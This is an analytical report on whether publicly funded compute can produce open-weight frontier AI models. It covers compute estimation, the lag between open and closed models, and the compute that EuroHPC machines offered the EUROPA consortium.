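# Public Compute and the Release of Open-Weight Frontier Models

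## What public compute and open-weight frontier models are

Public compute is computing capacity that governments pay for and provide to selected users, mostly researchers and small companies. It can be time on a state supercomputer, a voucher for a commercial cloud service, or rental below the market price. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Supporters of public compute often hope it will lead to strong open-weight models, so that the technology does not stay with the few companies that can afford to build it. A public consortium in Switzerland has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It is much harder to say whether governments can produce a model near the world's best this way.

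### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and guesses what comes next. The numbers in that calculation are called weights, or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the values that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. To train a model, developers start with random weights and feed in text cut into tokens (fragments about as long as a short word). They compare the model's guess with the token that actually came next, then adjust the weights slightly to make the guess more accurate. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned. Training is expensive, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

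That spending produces a file. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that its file is 1.56 terabytes.

Most users never handle such a file. They send requests to a paid service that runs the model on the provider's computers. The provider can log the requests, refuse some of them, change the model or withdraw it. Some providers also sell a limited form of fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. Structured access means using or studying a model through a controlled service like this, without having the weights.

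Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without a provider. A hospital can run it on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. A researcher can look at the internal calculations, which a service usually hides. Anyone can fine-tune the model, including to remove its safeguards, and share the altered copy. The developer cannot undo the release. A hosting site can take the file down, but existing copies remain, and the developer cannot force a correction on users as the operator of a service can. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

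(Downloading is not the same as running. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to serve or fine-tune, so "anyone can use it" is truer of small models than of Kimi K3.)

Models fall into three broad groups:

- Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, which outsiders can reach only through a service.
- Open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes anything else.
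- Fully open models, such as OLMo from the American non-profit Ai2, which come with their training data, code and records.

In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) treats openness as a spectrum and places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data. Licences also differ. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. People often call all of these models "open source", which overstates what most developers share. With the weights alone, a user can adapt a model but cannot retrace how its developer made it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none came with the information about training data that the definition requires.

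### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ways to estimate it.

One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how to adjust each weight takes about four more.

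"Active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 896 experts, of which 16 process each token, and 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Using the total in the formula would overstate the training compute by a factor of about 27.

A hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would have a training compute of 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula leaves out some of the computation that long texts require, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

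The other method starts from the hardware, and it is the one to use on a public grant, because programmes hand out machine time rather than FLOP:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that a training run achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. An allocation is a share of a public machine granted for a set period. Suppose a programme allocates a project 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip for one hour), as 200 chips for 500 hours, or 1,800,000 seconds. If each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the figure for Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 40%, the allocation provides 200 × 1,800,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10²³ FLOP. That is enough to train the invented model above, with a sixth of the allocation left over.

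The grant might not cover the full training run, though. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range of utilisation for language models. At 20%, the same grant provides only 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, well short of what the run needs. The type of chip matters even more, so a total of GPU-hours means little unless the chip is specified. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) converted the GPU-hours of two real models to FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation for each. The first used 200,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about 10²³ FLOP, and the second used 370,000 hours on H100s, or 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An hour on the newer chip provided about 3.3 times as much compute.

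Neither formula covers all the compute a project needs. Under the Commission's rules, a developer who generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100, but may leave out evaluations and failed experiments. The rules also exclude the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. These omissions make sense for regulating finished models, but they can mislead planners of a public programme, because a team allocated only enough compute for its final training run has none left for the experiments it needs to design that run.

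### Two tests for "frontier"

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. Capability is hard to measure, and impossible to measure before a model exists, so regulators often use training compute as a proxy. The AI Act targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

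A model can pass a test of training compute and fail a test of capability. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, was a very large training run. Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI's later GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the change to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the later stages that refine a model after it has learned from bulk text. A ranking by compute would therefore put GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable. A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, because a model that crossed 10²⁵ FLOP several years ago still passes, however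 far behind it has fallen.

Capability is the better test for judging what the public gets for its money, but compute is still useful for working out what a programme could afford.

Under a strict capability test, there may be no open-weight frontier models. In a ranking of 1 September 2026 that Mozilla reproduces, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The usual measure of this gap is the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026. In practice, people call models this close behind "open-weight frontier models". The framework from Tse and colleagues likewise covers open-weight models whose capabilities "approach or match" the frontier in areas that matter for risk.

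### The forms of public compute

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is the most thorough survey of what governments offer. It defines public compute as initiatives that "use government funds to provide particular groups with access to compute resources". Davies and Vipra call this definition loose, and it covers several quite different arrangements.

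The oldest form of public compute is the state-owned supercomputer. The US Department of Energy runs supercomputers at its national laboratories, and the EU and its member states share the cost of the EuroHPC machines. Users apply, and those selected get an allocation of computing time. Governments built many of these machines for physics and climate simulation, using ordinary processors rather than the GPUs that AI training needs. Newer ones, such as Britain's AI Research Resource, are meant for AI.

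A government can also join smaller facilities, public or private, into a shared network. China has gone furthest in doing this. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes a national grid of computing centres, led by Huawei and the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory, which researchers pay to use much as they would for electricity. Davies and Vipra doubt that decentralised provision has yet proved itself on a national scale. Training poses an additional difficulty because developers of the largest models concentrate their chips in single clusters, and a network with a huge total capacity may have no single site big enough for a frontier run.

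The remaining forms leave the machines privately owned. With vouchers, the state gives money to the user, who spends it at a commercial provider. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) reports that some Chinese cities cover 40% to 50% of the cost this way. With subsidised rental, the state pays the provider, which charges eligible users less. Both are quick to set up because nobody has to build a supercomputer, but much of the money can go to the large cloud companies whose dominance it was supposed to reduce.

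"Public" here refers to who pays for the compute. Others want it to mean more. The campaign group Common Wealth argues for public ownership, and the Mozilla Foundation wants public AI to create open, shared resources. A programme may or may not have those aims. A start-up that trains a closed model with a government voucher is using public compute, and so is a university that uses publicly funded compute and publishes everything.

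If a state-owned telecoms company builds a cluster from its own revenue and trains only its own products on it, the cluster is not public compute. The state owns the chips, but no government programme paid for them and no outside group can use them. The case is less clear if the treasury pays and the company still keeps the cluster to itself. It seems better to require that somebody other than the owner gets access, because if the company itself could count as the "particular group", any subsidy to a firm with a data centre would qualify and the term would stop being useful. Peng Cheng Laboratory's supercomputers meet this condition because the state runs them and Huawei used them to train some of its Pangu models.

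Donated cloud credits are harder to classify. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions, and companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia gave cloud credits. If Microsoft gave the same credits directly to a university, nobody would call them public compute. Sending them through a federal programme changes who chooses the recipients, but Microsoft still pays. Davies and Vipra count the whole pilot as public compute, which is reasonable for a survey of policies. An assessment of what public money achieves should count the donations separately, since the companies might have given them anyway.

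### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting open-weight frontier models from public compute needs all of the following to be true.

1. Compute brings capability. More training compute gives a better model, reliably enough that a shortage of it is what keeps most developers away from the frontier.
2. Public programmes can supply enough compute to one project. A large national total does not help if a programme divides it among hundreds of users.
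3. The recipients turn the compute into a capable model. For this they also need data, engineers and the wish to build a general model rather than do other research.
4. The recipients release the weights. Nothing in the definition of public compute obliges them to.
5. This would not have happened otherwise. The technical word is additionality: if the recipient would have rented the same chips commercially, or if some company was about to release an equally good model, the programme added little.

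The argument needs every premise to hold, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the conclusion would have about a one-in-three chance.

Whether anyone should release such a model is a separate question. All five premises could be true of a model that makes some serious crime much easier, and that would be a reason against the programme. The usual approach is to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. One can also consistently favour open weights and think that public compute is a poor way to get them.

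## How closely capability follows training compute in open-weight models

The first premise is that more training compute gives a better model, and that a shortage of compute keeps most developers from reaching the frontier. Open-weight models are a test of this premise because most of their developers have far less compute than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These developers are behind by months rather than years, with estimates ranging from under two months to ten.

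### One scale for many tests

No single AI benchmark can track the lag between open and closed models over several years, because a benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

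Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Together they predict the model's score on the benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope sets how sharply the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore good at separating two models close to 145 but nearly useless for separating models at 110 and 120, because both would score close to zero.

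Epoch AI can put different benchmarks on a common scale because many of the same models have been tested on more than one. If the same ten models do well on one test and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a new model tested only on the second can still be placed on the scale. Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes all at once. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

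Epoch AI then fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. ECI is calculated without using training compute, so any tendency for the two to rise together is not built into the method.

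### How long the lag is

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open score had trailed the best closed score by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). The average difference in score was 7 points (0 to 14). At times there was no gap, as when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

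Epoch AI used a different procedure in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. This is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, since four months is well inside the October interval and the procedure and period both changed.

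"Not significantly better" is also a generous test for open models. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap is equivalent to a lag of almost seven months.

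Later estimates of the lag between open and closed models are mostly shorter. Mozilla reports a gap of 5 points on 1 September 2026, or about four months of frontier progress. It also fitted trends to task-length data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and estimated a lag of 4.4 months. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so that lag means the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. Open models were doubling their task length faster, every 3.9 months.

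The newest measurement, by Raschka in December 2026, uses a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open model to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared in the intervening 29 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. These release-day figures show open models at their best, whereas Epoch AI's daily average also includes the days between releases, when the lag grows.

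Measuring each benchmark separately gives much longer lags. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks set thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months (the same 130 days that Raschka found). From about 110 such crossings, the analysis estimated the current lag at 4 to 6 months on nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on eight with private ones. It found the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since.

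### Why the measurements disagree

Part of the difference between scores on public and private benchmarks probably comes from leakage. Test questions published online can end up in the training data, and developers can also train models on similar questions to raise their scores. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks for this reason, and that its own figures may therefore understate the lag.

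The private figures are also flawed, mostly in ways that make the lag look longer. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower the score. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics benchmarks. If closed models are also tested more often, they have more chances to reach a given score early by luck. The true lag on unfamiliar problems is probably longer than four months, but 8 to 10 months is not a reliable estimate.

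The measured lag depends on the mix of tests as much as on their secrecy. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared Kimi K3 with the US frontier on two indices. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI calculation. It was very good at coding, but on FrontierMath it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Open models can also lag further in particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about 7 months in reasoning about furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at 6 to 7 months in hacking.

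The estimated lag also depends on which groups of models are compared. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, on the same index that gives a lag of three to four months for open models. Chinese models and open models were different groups for much of that period, because many of the leading open-weight models in 2023 and 2024 were American, including Meta's Llama series.

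All of these lags start from a closed model's release, but companies often have stronger models they have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its restricted launch on 7 April. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, compared with 155.5 for Kimi K3 in July, and projected that the leading Chinese developers would need until late December to match it. That would be more than eight months after the launch, but the forecast relies on trend lines and could easily be wrong.

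In 2026, the lag is roughly four to six months on public tests of general ability. Raschka's figure shows that a strong release can briefly shorten it to two months. The evidence suggests that the lag is longer for work that developers could not prepare for.

### The compute behind the models

Few companies publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. The table shows some of the figures Epoch AI had collected by May 2026, with ECI scores from that time. DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot (Kimi) are Chinese developers of open-weight models.

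| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | open | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
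| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | open | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | no score |

The open models in the table all used at least 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but none reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The closed models used roughly eight to a hundred times as much compute as the open ones. Five and a half months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of its score with about an eleventh of the compute. xAI's Grok 4 may have used seven or eight times as much compute as GPT-5, but it scored lower.

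Kimi K3 came out after Epoch AI compiled these figures, but its training compute can be roughly estimated from its size. With 104 billion active parameters, it needs about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP for each trillion training tokens, so it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 16 trillion tokens. By the same formula, Llama 3.1 405B trained on nearly that many in 2024. Since then, the amount of training data per active parameter has grown by a factor of 3.1 each year, according to Epoch AI, so Kimi K3 probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have needed about 106 trillion tokens to reach the compute estimated for GPT-5. Epoch AI lists no compute estimates for the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the current gap is unknown.

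These figures give a first idea of how much compute a public programme would have to supply. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, Kimi K2.5 would take about 4 million GPU-hours to train and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 6.7 million. Neither estimate includes compute for experiments.

### How much of the lag compute explains

The best evidence on the effect of compute alone comes from models that one developer released together in several sizes, because the staff and methods are much the same and the models differ mainly in compute. Meta's three Llama 3.1 models, all released in July 2024, are a good example. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, the smallest used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 118, the middle one used 7.9 × 10²⁴ and scored 126, and the largest used 3.8 × 10²⁵ and scored 128. From the smallest to the largest, compute rose 32-fold and the score rose by 9.6 points, or about 6.4 points for each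 tenfold increase in compute.

A tenfold shortage of compute corresponds to 6.4 points, which the frontier gains in five and a half months at its rate of 14 points a year. Such a shortage could therefore account for a lag about as long as the one measured. Qwen3-235B used a fourteenth of GPT-5's estimated compute, which predicts a gap of about 7 points, but it scored only 4 points lower and was released in almost the same month. Alibaba would have needed about three times the compute to make up that 3-point difference by scale alone.

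This is only a rough calculation, because the rate varies so much. From the middle Llama model to the largest, scores rose by only 3.4 points per tenfold increase in compute. Between two sizes of Yi, a Chinese open-weight family from 2023, they rose by about 20, though the scores of such old models are very uncertain. At these rates, a tenfold shortage of compute could mean a delay of anywhere from three months to well over a year. Within each family, though, more compute gave a better model.

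Training compute is a much poorer guide to progress over time. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 133. A year later, DeepSeek-V3.2 used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 146. The score rose 13 points, nearly as much as the frontier gains in a year, while training compute rose by about a quarter. Much of that year's progress across the industry came from reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem before answering. These models also use more compute for each answer, which training compute does not include.

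Post-training can outweigh a difference in scale between models from the same company. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max used about three times as much compute as Qwen3-235B, on a speculative estimate, but scored about a point lower. The version of Qwen3-235B tested was a reasoning model, and the version of Qwen3-Max was not. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more recent example, is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Its lag at release was a month shorter than Kimi K3's. Moonshot did not have to train a new model from scratch, although it may have used a lot of compute on the post-training.

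### Substitutes for compute

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether developers can make up for having a tenth of their rivals' compute. Anthropic's total spending on compute in 2025 was more than ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Ho considers three ways to compensate. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one.

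One way to make up for a shortage of chips is to invent better algorithms. The shortage itself gives a developer good reason to take risks on efficient designs, and DeepSeek came up with several, including MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* distinguishes this kind of innovation from those that only reduce the compute needed for training. But new algorithms need testing, and most of the compute that AI companies buy goes on experiments. Some inventions also bring larger savings at larger scale, which favours the developers with the most chips. Google and OpenAI developed the modern transformer-based language model and the reasoning model, and neither was short of compute. Ho thinks developers with less compute probably innovate more slowly than those with more.

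Developers with less compute can also copy methods that others have developed. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, and DeepSeek-R1 used perhaps a tenth of o1's compute. Knowing that a method works saves a great deal of searching. Copying still takes time, because even a developer who understood a new method immediately would need months to train a model with it. Developers who copy also still need to run experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on these than on final training runs. Richer companies can copy from them in turn, most easily from those that publish their work.

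Ho finds distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, the most promising of the three. It can require little text, as when DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to pass some of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude, and Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens that way.

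The savings from distillation vary with the test. DeepSeek distilled R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, into a series of Qwen2.5 models. On AIME, a mathematics contest, R1 scored 80%, the 32-billion-parameter version 73%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version 29%. On MATH, an easier set of problems, the smallest version still scored 84%, against R1's 97%, so MATH alone would overstate the savings. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Ai2 made it, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on those savings.

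He concludes that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap "several times" but probably not close it, and that the other two methods do not help poorer developers much more than richer ones. He calls the evidence limited. His estimate fits the threefold advantage that Qwen3-235B seems to have had over the Llama rate, but this is weak support because it comes from one model with an uncertain score.

Distillation also works only while somebody else has a stronger model and lets others use it, and companies can keep their best models to themselves. It does not replace the reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, that reasoning models need. If an open-weight model learned from Claude's answers, part of the compute behind it was Anthropic's, so its own training total understates the compute required. A publicly funded team that had the same number of chips but could not distil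 from a closed model should therefore expect a worse result.

The lag between open and closed models has not widened as much as the difference in spending might suggest. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions, Nathan Lambert was surprised by this, though he also thinks closed models are more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. The most likely explanation is that open developers had enough compute to reproduce each advance soon after someone else made it, but would need more to lead.

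### What comes with compute

In all of these comparisons between companies, a developer that can afford more chips can also afford better staff and more data, so the chips may not be why its models are better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, by Ho's figures, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* points out that closed services may also learn from users' feedback, which people running downloaded weights on their own machines do not automatically supply. Success also brings in money for more compute, so compute and capability influence each other. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its models improved enormously over that time, as did almost everything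 else about the company.

Differences in data and skill can affect capability as much as a large gap in compute. Gopher, an early DeepMind language model, used about a tenth of the compute of two open model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to match their scores on a test of everyday reasoning. The comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, from an online debate about algorithmic progress, notes that nothing in the published description of Gopher obviously explains this. Possible reasons include better data and small, undocumented practical decisions.

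A table of leading models also omits developers who had enough compute but did not produce a leading model. Meta used 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Llama 4 Scout, which was released in April 2025 and scored 129. DeepSeek's updated V3, released less than two weeks earlier, used 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 136. Neither was a reasoning model, and Meta had plenty of money and engineers. The 7-point gap equals about six months of frontier progress. The table therefore shows that about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP was enough for a very good team in 2025, but not that a typical team with the same compute would have produced a model as good as Qwen3.

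To isolate the effect of compute, one team would have to train the same kind of model several times with the same data sources and post-training, changing only the amount of compute. The Llama 3.1 family comes close, but Meta may have used the largest model to help train the smaller ones, which would understate the benefit of extra compute. A team could get cleaner evidence by training each size independently and testing all of them on private benchmarks.

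Even that would only measure the effect of compute on a team that already knows how to use it. To find out how a grant of compute affects the teams that apply for one, a funder could choose by lottery among applications it judged equally good, or compare the projects just above its cut-off with those just below, and test both groups' models a year or two later. The groups would start with similar staff and data, so a difference in their models could reasonably be attributed to the grant. A programme might make hundreds of small awards but very few of 4 million GPU-hours, so a funder could run this comparison for small models long before it could for models near the frontier.

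## How much compute public programmes can give one project

Kimi K2.5 would take about 4 million GPU-hours to train on H100 chips. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany, provides that many in a week. Governments therefore have enough chips to train at least some strong models, and whether the second premise holds depends on how they allocate them.

The allocation to one project determines whether anyone can train a frontier model on public compute, and it is usually a few per cent of a machine or less. This allocation is often confused with a country's total public capacity and with the size of its largest machine. Total capacity determines how much research the country can support, and the largest machine limits the size of a single training run, because developers usually keep most of a run on one site.

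### Public machines and private ones

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 machines that started up between 2019 and early 2025. To be included, a machine needed AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Companies owned about 40% of the total performance in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, and the rest had mixed ownership.

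The largest machines have also shifted from public to company ownership. In June 2023 the largest was still Frontier, which belongs to the US Department of Energy. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of Colossus's performance and cost $600 million. Since 2019, the performance of the leading company machines had grown 2.7-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.5 to 2.9), and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold (1.6 to 2.2). At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance doubles every two years.

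Epoch AI reports that total computing capacity is growing 2.7-fold a year for companies and 1.8-fold for the public sector. But a company can raise its total by building data centres to answer users' questions, which does not let it train a larger model. The totals therefore exaggerate how far public bodies have fallen behind in training.

The data also cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, according to Pilz and colleagues. They probably missed more private machines than public ones, because governments publish more about theirs. The true public share in 2025 was therefore probably below 15%.

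The gap between the largest public and private machines has widened since. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading machine in June 2026 would perform 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and xAI's Colossus 2 appears to have passed that. In 2025, Epoch AI recorded plans for Colossus 2 to have 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, perform 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second and draw about 1,560 megawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing equipment at Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of power, the most of any operating AI data centre. If performance rises in proportion to power, Colossus 2 can perform at least 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. El Capitan has about 5% of that performance and JUPITER about 3%.

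A public machine does not have to match Colossus 2 to train a frontier model. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs, not counting experiments. By that measure, El Capitan, with 22% of Colossus's performance, was big enough in March 2025 for the largest run then known. JUPITER would need about 80 days at 40% utilisation to supply the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI speculatively attributes to GPT-5. But the run would need the entire machine, so hundreds of other projects would have to wait.

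### What the EU gave EUROPA

The EU has come closest to setting aside a large block of public compute for one frontier model. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating countries, has bought twelve supercomputers. On 13 February 2026, the European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition for time on these machines. EuroHPC offered the winner up to 2.5% of its overall computing capacity for one year, on one or more machines suited to AI (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

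Cineca, the Italian centre that runs the Leonardo supercomputer, lists the conditions in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). A private company based in the EU and under EU control had to lead each bid. The company needed to have already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters, and the new model had to have open weights and at least 400 billion parameters. The organisers also wanted a model that could outperform the state of the art.

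A minimum number of parameters does little to ensure that a model is strong. The organisers asked for modular designs such as mixtures of experts, so a team could meet the 400-billion-parameter minimum with few active parameters and very little training compute, and the resulting model might be weak.

On 19 June, the European Commission named the EUROPA consortium as the winner (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn, a Milan company that sells AI to banks, governments and other regulated customers, leads the consortium, which also includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research society. Domyn already had models of 263 and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

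The prize is a percentage, so converting it to FLOP takes some assumptions. Four machines provide nearly all of EuroHPC's operating AI capacity:

| Machine | AI chips (approximate) | 16-bit peak per chip (FLOP per second) | Total (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 10¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| LUMI, Finland | 11,900 AMD MI250X | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| MareNostrum 5, Spain | 4,500 Nvidia H100 | 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ |
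| Leonardo, Italy | 13,800 Nvidia A100 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Together they can perform about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so at 40% utilisation the grant is

3.7 × 10¹⁹ × 0.025 × 31,500,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is slightly above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It is about 8 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, or two weeks on the whole machine.

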